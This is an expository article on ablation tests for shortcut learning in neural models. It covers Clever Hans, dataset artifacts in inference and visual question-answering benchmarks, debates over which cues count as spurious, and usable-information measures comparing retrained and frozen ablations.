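# Ablation tests for shortcuts in neural models: does a benchmark score depend on the intended task?

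## Benchmarks, shortcuts and the idea of an ablation test

A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI models. An ablation test checks what such a score depends on. The experimenter removes or degrades part of the model's input (one of two texts, the question, the picture, the order of the words) and measures how much the score falls. If a model still answers most questions about photographs correctly without the photographs, something other than their content accounts for much of its score.

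A neural model is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule the model ends up applying, so researchers judge the model mostly by its answers.

### What a score stands for

An item is one benchmark question or example together with its correct answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric counts a response as correct if it exactly matches the stored answer.

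Scores on grade-school word problems matter mainly because readers take them as evidence of an underlying ability. This inference is usually fair for a child, since one who gets a fresh page of problems right has almost certainly worked them out. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure, and researchers often don't examine it when they test models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

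The usual safeguard is to test a model on items it has not seen. Designers split one large pool of items at random, train on one part and score on the other. This catches a model that has only memorised its training items. It does not catch a model that relies on an artifact, a regularity introduced by the way the dataset was made, because both parts came from the same process and contain the same regularity.

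A widely used fake-news corpus contains 21,417 genuine articles from a single newswire and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the news agency's name in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The two classes had no subject labels in common, so a classifier that received only the subject label reached a perfect F1 score of 1.000 (F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of fake predictions that are correct). Removing the labels, the agency name and thousands of duplicates lowered an ordinary text classifier's score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because editorial style still revealed the source. On a separately built collection of short political claims, the same kind of classifier ranked true and false statements only slightly better than chance. Some of that drop may come from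 the change of format, but the models seem to have learned very little about truth.

Networks can pick up artifacts that people don't notice. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Liu and He trained networks to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from. The best network got 84.7% right, while twenty human experts got 45.4% and guessing gives 33%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trace much of the networks' success to resolution. The collections hold pictures of different native sizes, and resizing them all to one size leaves faint patterns that a network can detect. Such traces of a source do little harm when every class comes from the same collection, but a model can use them as a shortcut when each class comes from a different source, as with the fake news.

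### Clever Hans

The classic ablation test predates computers and was done on a horse. In Berlin in 1904, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that seemed to add, read, know the calendar and name musical notes, tapping out the answers with a forefoot. A deliberate trick was unlikely, because von Osten charged no admission and Hans often answered strangers when von Osten was away. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he found out what the answers depended on.

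Pfungst first tested Hans with questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. An assistant held up number cards that the horse could see but the people present could not. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the card. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31.

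So the horse was getting information from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of the horse's view. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions (6%) correctly when he could not see the questioner and 50 of 56 (89%) when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so the difference can't be due to the blinders upsetting him.

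In an earlier attempt, the blinders were too small, and Hans strained to see round them. Of 108 trials, Pfungst was sure in only 25 that Hans had not seen the questioner, and Hans got 24% of those right. In another 39, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had caught a glimpse, and Hans got 72% right. Counting all 64 trials as "blindfolded" would give a success rate of about half and suggest that the horse did not need to see. Several observers drew that conclusion, and a Berlin newspaper printed it.

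Pfungst eventually spotted the cue Hans was using. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and at the right number they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. To confirm this, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until 14, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst concluded that Hans could not read, count or calculate, and that any thinking behind the performance was the questioner's.

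In benchmark terms, the question put to Hans was the intended signal, which is the part or property of the input that a test's designers want the answer to depend on. Pfungst mostly kept the intended signal and removed the suspected cue, and the horse's accuracy collapsed. He also did the opposite, leaving the cue in place without asking the question, even in a whisper, and the horse was as accurate as before. Most tests on neural models follow this second pattern because designers know what the intended signal is and can remove it, but they seldom know in advance what the cue might be.

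The episode made animal researchers wary of any experiment in which a person who knows the answer stands near the subject, and some built apparatus to keep the two apart, as *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* recounts.

### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard description of the problem in machines. They sort the decision rules a network might apply into four levels, each narrower than the last, and illustrate them with a toy task of classifying pictures as stars or moons.

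1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Say star whenever there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these have latched on to accidents of the particular pictures and fail on new ones from the same source.
3. Rules that also succeed on new pictures from the same source, which is all that an ordinary benchmark asks for.
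4. The intended rule, which keeps working on pictures that differ systematically from the training set.

In the toy data, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore classify the images by shape, position or number of white pixels, and all three rules would work equally well on a test set from the same source. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes.

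The same article describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and used the rate of pneumonia there to make its predictions.

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the benchmark by using a cue instead of the intended signal, and fails when that cue no longer predicts the answer. Researchers disagree about which cues count as shortcuts.

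Geirhos and colleagues borrow Morgan's Canon from animal psychology and advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well. They add that networks may well have such abilities, but a dataset score alone doesn't show it. Ablation can also provide evidence against a shortcut. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) addressed the criticism that models trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments exploit patterns in the sequence of choices and ignore the task. Systematically removing parts of the prompts showed that the models used information differently depending on the task, which is hard to explain by shortcut learning alone.

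### Two task formats

Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of benchmark. In natural language inference an item has two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must say how they relate. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the best-known early example, SNLI, with 570,152 pairs. They showed paid online workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new captions. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave these models:

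- "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true (entailment).
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral).
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false (contradiction).

The caption serves as the premise and the worker's sentence as the hypothesis. The intended signal is the relation between them. Because each worker wrote one sentence of each type, the three classes are nearly equal in size and random guessing gets about 33%. Bowman and colleagues made sure that no photograph's caption appeared in both the training and the test set. But workers following the same instructions wrote the hypotheses for both sets, so any habit they had when writing, say, a false sentence could appear in both.

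In visual question answering, an item consists of an image, a question about it and an answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 760,000 questions, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" and "What is the mustache made of?". They asked the question writers to stump an imaginary smart robot and told them to ask only questions that require the image to answer, which makes the image the intended signal. Ten other people then answered each question, and a model's answer gets full marks if at least three of them gave it. The chance level is the score expected without any informative input. Because some open-ended answers are far more common than others, a model that always gives the most common answer is a better measure of chance than uniform guessing.

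### Ablating the input

Input ablation means removing, replacing or scrambling part of the input to see how performance changes. A partial-input test is an ablation that gives the model only some components of each item. A hypothesis-only test withholds the premise, a blind test withholds the image, and a choices-only test withholds the question from a multiple-choice item. A frozen test applies the ablation only when evaluating a finished model, while a retrained test also applies it during training so that the model can adapt to the reduced input.

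In machine learning, "ablation" more often means removing part of the model, such as a layer, to find out whether that part is useful. In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), Benjamin Heinzerling proposed doing the same with datasets. He suggested giving the model incomplete input, shuffling the words, or replacing the nouns and verbs with random ones, and being suspicious if the score stays high. Pfungst's blinders were this kind of ablation, because they removed part of the horse's visual input.

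In an adversarial perturbation, an attacker also alters the input, often too slightly for a person to notice, but leaves the correct answer unchanged and tries to make the model give a wrong one. A partial-input test removes information that should be needed to answer, so the worrying result is that the model still answers correctly.

Suppose an inference benchmark has 3,000 test items split equally among three classes, so guessing scores 33%. A model scores 88% when given both the premise and the hypothesis, and 65% when given only the hypothesis. Without the premises, it keeps 32 of its 55 points above guessing, or 58%. Several different situations could produce these figures.

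- The hypotheses may betray the answer completely in some items and not at all in others. If the model knows the answer in a share *c* of items and guesses in the rest, then *c* + (1 − *c*)/3 = 0.65, and *c* is about 0.475. But a weak hint in every hypothesis could produce the same total.
- With both texts available, the model may still lean on the cue in the hypothesis and use the premise only to pick up the last 23 points. Or it may compare the texts every time and ignore the cue. The totals do not even settle how far the correct answers coincide: anywhere from 1,590 to 1,950 items could be right in both conditions.
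- The 23 points may have little to do with inference. Counting the words that the two texts share also requires both texts.
- If 65% comes from a retrained test, it describes what a model can extract from the hypotheses, which the 88% model may never have done. If it comes from a frozen test, the missing premise may have thrown the model off, and the hypotheses may hold more information than the score suggests.
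- The cue may be a fair part of the task, something that a competent human reader would use as well.

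## When a predictive cue counts as a shortcut

Researchers have proposed several ways to tell a shortcut from a fair cue. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither quantity causes the other, but this definition includes some dependable cues. For example, moonlight and the tides are related only because the moon's phase affects both, yet a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

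In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers that deal with spurious cues and found that only 12 appealed to causation. More often, researchers objected to a cue because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or was something a person would not use (53). These objections can conflict. For example, a developer who wants a system to read scans better than any doctor has little reason to reject a cue because doctors don't use it. The objection about new data also depends on which data the researcher has in mind, since no cue holds on every conceivable dataset.

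### Competency problems

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a much stricter rule for language-understanding tasks, under which no single word should carry any information about the answer. In a task with three classes, the items containing any given word should divide equally among the three. Gardner and colleagues call a task with this property a competency problem.

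Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent speaker knows that it can also be negated or sarcastic and would not judge a review by that word alone. In their view, meaning comes from how words combine, and the correlation mostly reflects how often reviewers use the word in praise. They accept that a developer who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the correlation, and they limit their rule to benchmarks meant to measure understanding.

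Real datasets deviate from an equal split by chance, so they use a significance test:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences in one class, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is uninformative. If a word occurs in 400 items, 180 of them in one of three balanced classes, then p is 0.45, p₀ is 1/3, and the denominator is √(0.2222/400), or 0.02357, so z = 0.1167/0.02357 = 4.95.

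For a single word chosen in advance, a z-statistic above 2.33 would be significant at the 1% level. But Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, the inference benchmark built from photo captions, and at that level about 280 harmless words would pass by chance. They therefore divided the 1% by 28,000, which raises the cut-off to about 4.96. The word with 180 items falls just below this cut-off, and one more item in the same class would put it above.

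The cut-off depends heavily on how common a word is. A word that occurs 40 times needs about 70% of its occurrences in one class, while a word that occurs 4,000 times needs only 37%. The test therefore picks up slight skews in very common words, such as "for" and "to" in neutral items. These skews seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words on their own to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model assigned a class a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words most associated with that class than for the 50 least associated.

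They also model how such skews arise. In the model, a writer thinks of reviews at random from a balanced language, but discards a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and thinks of another. The share of "amazing" reviews that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), or 67% if r is one half. Collecting more reviews from the same writers makes the skew easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

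Gardner and colleagues do not treat every correlation with a high z as an artifact. They also applied the test to a grammatical task, deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". After the verb "have", a phrase with "of" almost always belongs to the noun. They don't count this as an artifact, because English grammar nearly determines the answer.

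### Informativeness and invariance

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a toy language of restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends on the verb phrase and the adjective, not on the dish. If reviewers happen to like pizza and 80% of pizza reviews are positive, the word "pizza" predicts positive sentiment, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any review.

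"Delicious" predicts praise too, but for a different reason. If nine in ten reviews of either kind avoid negation, then 90% of the reviews that call a dish delicious or not delicious are positive. This can happen without any bias, because people say "is delicious" more often than "isn't disappointing". For the verb phrase and the adjective both to be uninformative on their own, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones would have to use negation, which is not how people write. Even then, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment. How well a word predicts sentiment on its own therefore doesn't show whether the sentiment depends on it.

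"Pizza" differs from "delicious" in how changing the word affects the correct answer. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, make this idea precise for models. Let Z be a property that an analyst thinks should not matter, such as the cuisine in "tasty Mexican food", and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z were z and all else were the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Similarly, a cue is spurious if changing it should leave the correct answer unchanged. Eisenstein suggests that designers concentrate on cues that are spurious in this sense and also predict the label.

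The criterion is harder to apply outside a toy language. Nobody observes the review that a writer would have written about another cuisine, and the statistical traces of invariance depend on what causes what. Veitch and colleagues compare two tasks:

- A model predicts a film's star rating from a review. The writer's opinion shapes the text, so an invariant model's predictions should not vary with genre among films that have the same rating.
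- A model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. Here the text shapes the votes. If books attract both more cheerful reviews and more votes, an invariant model's predictions should not vary with the review's sentiment at all.

A model generally cannot meet both requirements on the same data, so the analyst has to know the causal structure first. Even then, it may not be clear whether a cue is spurious. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful, and Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge whether such a link between enthusiasm and helpfulness is spurious. Eisenstein likewise concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task.

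### The limits of balancing

Adding or deleting items until no cue predicts the answer may not spare a designer these judgements. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this does too little or too much. In a four-item training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, each word appears once in each class, so the set passes the single-word rule. A model can still memorise the four pairs without learning what the words mean. It will then probably get "not very good" wrong, because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

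Balancing pairs of words as well would make "not good" positive half the time, so a model could no longer learn anything about negation from the four items. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing for a model to learn.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) encountered the first half of this problem on real data in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. They weighted the training items of SNLI and two other datasets so that thousands of individual words became less predictive of any label. Models trained on the weighted data were somewhat less biased, but they still did better when a word appeared with its usual label. Two-word sequences also became more predictive after the weighting.

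Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. Writers leave most of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as that elephants are taller than zebras and that people are happy to receive a gift. Each default has exceptions, so under the strict rule each is a correlation to remove. A model trained on data with as many unhappy recipients as happy ones could not learn that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

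Defaults can also mislead. A sentiment model that Schwartz and Stanovsky tried labeled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't indicate whether the writer liked the film. They would rather have a model abstain or ask for more context in such cases. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, which they want models to unlearn.

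Their argument is mainly about training data, so a compromise with Gardner and colleagues is possible. Designers could leave ordinary defaults in the training set and write test items that break them. A model would then need to know that gifts usually please people, and also to notice when a text describes one that didn't.

### Knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts

Background knowledge causes a similar dispute in tests of vision. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a non-visual shortcut as any pattern that makes the image redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding. The paper distinguishes two sources of such patterns, but the definition applies regardless of source.

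A knowledge-based shortcut uses facts that a language model learned before it was tested on the benchmark. For example, a model asked how tall the refrigerator in a video is can give a typical height for refrigerators. A statistical shortcut uses regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". The depth questions in another benchmark, CV-Bench, ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions where they appear, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 where it appears.

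The two kinds of cue fail in different circumstances. Knowing the typical size of a refrigerator helps in kitchens outside the benchmark, but misleads when a refrigerator is unusually small. The habit of answering "2" to counting questions will probably fail once someone else writes the questions. Some cues fit both descriptions. For example, dishwashers vary little in size, and a model could learn this from general reading or from other answers in the benchmark.

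Brown and colleagues built an audit to measure how much of a benchmark a model can answer using such patterns, but they let the designer decide whether to rewrite a question, vary the answers or accept the bias. Accepting it can be reasonable when training a household robot, which ought to know how tall refrigerators are. But if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can measure objects by sight, that knowledge lets the model answer without measuring.

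### Availability and predictivity

A cue distorts a score only if models use it, and networks do not always rely on the most predictive cue. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

In Hermann and colleagues' basic experiment, each item has two hidden numbers. The sign of one matches the correct class 90% of the time, and the sign of the other 85%. The researchers mixed both numbers into a list of 100 input values, but made the less reliable one 64 times as large. The two numbers are correlated, so even an ideal classifier's decisions partly follow the less reliable one. They therefore calculated a statistically optimal classifier's decisions and measured how far each network departed from them. The networks relied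 too much on the large, less reliable cue, and this bias grew with depth. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of the bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed a very wide network with one such layer, using several approximations. They found that the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ, where a is the cue's scale in the input and μ is how far it separates the two classes. Cues with 90% and 85% predictivity have μ of about 1.28 and 1.04. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the 85% cue once that cue's scale is about a quarter larger than the other's. A purely linear network has no preference for scale.

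The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the class, and a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less reliable. In photographs of birds, the background usually fills more of the picture than the bird does, and networks relied on it more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings.

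A cue's availability and its correlation with the answer are harder to separate outside synthetic data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability rises with that correlation. Still, a network's reliance on a cue is poor evidence that the cue is the most reliable one in the data, because a model can rely on an easier cue even when the benchmark contains a more reliable intended signal.

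### Three hard cases

Doctors are supposed to use disease prevalence as a cue. Suppose a certain shadow on a chest X-ray is eight times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. In a hospital where 5% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 30% chance of having the disease. In a hospital where 40% have pneumonia, the chance is 84%. The network that recognised hospitals by their metal tokens also exploited differences in prevalence between hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes this network and draws on 158,323 X-rays from three institutions.

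Moving a token would not change the patient's lungs, so the token is spurious by the invariance criterion, and it is also easy for a network to extract. The patient's age is harder to classify. Changing the age in the question would not change the scan, but it could change a good doctor's diagnosis. Brown and colleagues would call knowing how common a disease is at that age a knowledge-based shortcut, and knowing how often "yes" is correct in the benchmark a statistical one. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, think population-level knowledge helps explain why models answer so many medical image questions without the images. That is a serious fault if the benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can read a scan, but some of that success is legitimate if it is supposed to test diagnosis.

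The criteria differ more sharply on negation words in inference items. In SNLI's training set, Serrano and colleagues counted 2,368 items with the word "nobody" that are contradictions and 13 that are not, which gives a z of about 68. This is a glaring artifact under the single-word rule, but it may not be one under the invariance criterion, because removing a negation often changes the correct answer.

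Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, resolve the conflict by asking whether changing a cue would change the label, and whether adding the cue to an item with a different label would produce the label it predicts. Changing or adding a director's name in a film review usually has no effect on the label. Changing "not" often does change the label, but adding it to an item with another label usually doesn't make "contradiction" the correct answer, so the word is necessary but not sufficient. A model should therefore use the word together with the premise rather than answer "contradiction" whenever it appears.

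Withholding the premise is therefore a much better test of the faulty rule than deleting "not" from the hypotheses. Deleting "not" should lower the score of even a perfect reader, whereas withholding the premise leaves the word in place and removes what it has to be compared with. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that negation is correlated with contradiction in text that paid workers wrote for a dataset, but not in text produced under more natural conditions, so a model that relies on the word alone is likely to fail elsewhere.

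Joshi and colleagues also warn that tests which keep a necessary cue but change its context can exaggerate how much a model relies on that cue. They studied word overlap, another cue that is necessary but not sufficient. Their test pairs shared most of their words, but the first text did not entail the second. One model got 93.6% of such pairs right in an ordinary benchmark and 56.2% in a purpose-built set. But the purpose-built sentences also contained constructions rare in the model's training data, so overlap may not account for the whole drop.

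In multiple-choice exams, the cue can be how the options relate to each other. Suppose a question asks which drug treats a bacterial throat infection and offers aspirin, ibuprofen, naproxen and amoxicillin. Three are painkillers and one is an antibiotic, so a model could pick the odd one out without seeing the question. If question writers often surround the right answer with three similar wrong ones, this strategy will work across the exam. The single-word test could miss this cue, since "amoxicillin" might be wrong as often as it is right in other questions.

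Under the invariance criterion, picking the odd one out does count as a shortcut. If two of the painkillers are replaced with an antifungal and an antiviral, no option stands out any more, but amoxicillin is still correct. Yet the strategy relies partly on knowledge of drugs, which is needed to spot the antibiotic, and partly on a statistical habit of the exam's writers. And if the question were "Which of these drugs is not a painkiller?", finding the odd one out would be the intended task.

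In each of these cases, whether the cue counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted to measure. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut relative to a given task. Before running an ablation, the experimenter also has to know which part of the input was supposed to matter. Of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but such a definition may not be specific enough. A benchmark for "medical image understanding" could permit or forbid the use of a patient's age. Unless its designers specify which, a model that scores 60% without the scans may be exploiting a flaw in the questions or using medical knowledge.

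## What the data allow and what a finished model uses

In a retrained ablation test, researchers train a model on reduced input to find out whether any model could do the task without the removed part. In a frozen test, they alter the input of a finished model to find out whether that model depends on the part they removed.

Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia by looking at the lungs, and an experimenter blacks out the lungs in every X-ray. The finished network's score falls to chance, but a new network trained on the blacked-out scans does quite well because it learns to use the hospitals' metal tokens. The benchmark therefore contains a shortcut that the original network didn't use. An experimenter who tested only the finished network would miss the shortcut, and one who tested only the new network might wrongly conclude that the original relied on it.

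### Usable information

Retrained tests have a mathematical counterpart called usable information. Claude Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure, the messages reveal the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but an army that can't break it learns almost nothing from them.

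Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class of models, V, such as all networks of one design. A model gives each possible answer a probability, and its penalty on an item is −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct one. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a quarter costs 2 bits, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. Usable information is the amount by which the input lowers the best achievable average penalty:

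H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here X is the input, Y is the correct answer and ∅ is an empty input. f[X](Y) is the probability that model f assigns to the correct answer given X, E is the average over items, and "inf" is the lowest value that models in the class can reach or approach. In practice, researchers train one model on the real inputs and another on empty ones, then compare their average penalties on held-out items.

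The class V has to include models that ignore their input, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. This condition guarantees that usable information is never negative, since the best model can disregard an unhelpful input. If the input is unrelated to the answer, the usable information is zero. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

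Measuring how much an inference benchmark's hypotheses reveal about the labels requires choosing a class of models. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of linear predictors, which can extract little from an input that encodes the answer in a highly nonlinear form. A chance-level score from a simple hypothesis-only classifier is therefore weak evidence that the hypotheses contain no cues, because a larger network might still find one.

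Processing an input can also raise its usable information, as decryption does, but never its Shannon information. An ablation that happens to simplify the input could therefore raise a model's score. With limited data, a very flexible model class may overfit, which makes the estimate of usable information less reliable. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error that tighten as the dataset grows or the class gets simpler.

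### Usable information in a single item

An average can hide a cue that is decisive in a few items and absent from the rest. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a version for individual items, pointwise V-information or PVI:

PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

The model g has trained on empty inputs and g′ on real ones. Averaged over the whole distribution, PVI equals usable information.

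Suppose an inference benchmark has three equally common labels and a model receives only the hypotheses. Without any input, the model's best prediction gives each label a probability of 1/3, for a log loss of 1.58 bits. Suppose also that 90% of the hypotheses beginning with "Nobody" are contradictions, the other two labels have 5% each, and the model has learned these proportions.

- "Nobody is outside" accompanies a caption about a crowded beach, so the correct label is contradiction. The model gives it 0.9, which costs 0.15 bits, and the item's PVI is 1.58 − 0.15 = 1.43.
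- "Nobody is swimming" accompanies a caption about an empty pool, so the correct label is entailment. The model gives it 0.05, which costs 4.32 bits, and the item's PVI is 1.58 − 4.32 = −2.74.

The model would have done better on the swimming item without the hypothesis. The average over the "Nobody" items is still about 1 bit, because the cue is right far more often than it is wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the items with the lowest PVI were mislabeled in the dataset.

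They applied the measure to SNLI, using BERT, a language model from 2018. Averaged over the three classes, the premise and hypothesis together held about 1.19 bits of usable information, while the hypothesis alone held 0.57 and the premise alone held none. So a BERT model trained only on the hypotheses can recover nearly half of the information it could get from both texts. Shuffling all the words removed less than 0.1 bits. These figures don't measure how much a BERT model trained on both texts relies on the hypothesis.

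The framework can also measure what one cue adds to another. In a dataset of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text held 0.724 bits of usable information, and 50 potentially offensive words alone held 0.490. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether these words predict the label only because posts that contain them are hostile in tone. They gave the model each post's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) and measured how much the words improved its predictions beyond that. The words still contributed 0.482 bits, so sentiment accounted for almost none of their predictive value.

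Retraining takes a lot of computation when there are many candidate cues, because listing the most informative words in a dataset would require a new model for every word. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore deleted one word at a time from the inputs of a finished model and recorded how much its penalty rose. In a benchmark where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, deleting "book" from ungrammatical sentences raised the penalty by 2.74 bits on average. This effect is large, but deleting a word can itself change whether a sentence is grammatical, and a test on a finished model can't separate that change from the loss of a cue.

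### What distant text contributes to prediction

The most thorough comparison of the two kinds of test concerns language models, which predict the next word from the text before it. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) asked whether more distant text helps prediction through its exact statements, its grammar, or only its topic.

O'Connor and Andreas trained models with the same design as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Such models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They ablated only the first 512 tokens of each passage, then scored the model's predictions of the next 256 tokens (mid range) and the 256 after those (long range). For each ablation, they trained a new model on text ablated in the same way, so that it could learn to use the information that remained.

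They then calculated the share of the usable information that each ablation removed. In terms of the average penalty L, it is:

ablated information = (L_ablated − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

L_full is the penalty with the 512 tokens intact, L_none the penalty without them, and L_ablated the penalty with the altered version. If these were 4.00, 4.20 and 4.08 bits, the early text would reduce the penalty by 0.20 bits, and the ablation would remove 0.08 bits of that benefit, or 40%. The ratio is near 0 when the ablation removes almost none of the benefit and near 1 when it removes almost all of it.

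Shuffling all the words in the early text removed 41% of the usable information at mid range and 84% at long range. The long-range figure is a share of a smaller total, because each word to be predicted already has at least 256 intact tokens before it, which leaves the earlier text less to add. Shuffling words only within their own sentences removed less than 15% at both distances, according to the paper's abstract. Much of the information lost in the full shuffle therefore probably came from the grouping of words into sentences and topics, not from the grammar inside each sentence.

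Deleting every word except the nouns removed only 20% of the text's usefulness for predicting the next word at mid range. (The abstract gives less than 15% for this ablation too, which doesn't match the detailed results.) A list of nouns shows what the article is about and which names are likely to come up again, though not who did what to whom.

O'Connor and Andreas also divided the vocabulary by frequency. The frequent words made up about 2% of word types but 80% of tokens, and the rest counted as rare. Keeping only the frequent words gave better predictions than keeping only the rare ones, at both distances. Both deletions removed more information than keeping only the nouns. Frequent words are not necessarily more informative per word, because keeping them left about four times as much text as keeping the rare words. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the kind of word from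 the effect of the amount of text.

These results describe what a model could learn to use. To test how the ablations affect a finished model, O'Connor and Andreas repeated them as frozen tests. They trained a model on ordinary text, sometimes blanking out the first 512 tokens to accustom it to missing context, and altered the words only at evaluation. The deletions did much more damage than in the earlier tests.

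The early text held the same information in both experiments, so the difference must come from the models. The retrained model was trained on thousands of passages that began with bare nouns and had learned how such a list relates to the text that follows. The finished model was trained on complete sentences, not on 512-token stretches without verbs or articles, and may have misidentified what kind of document its input was. A model trained without distant verbs and function words predicts nearly as well as one trained with them, but someone who ran only the frozen test could have concluded that those words are vital for prediction.

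### When the finished model is the subject

Sometimes researchers want to study the finished model itself. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) altered the input of a finished LSTM, a kind of network that reads text one word at a time. They write that their design requires this mismatch between training and testing because they wanted to find out how much context a normally trained model uses. The losses they measured are upper bounds and would probably have been smaller if the model had also trained on altered text.

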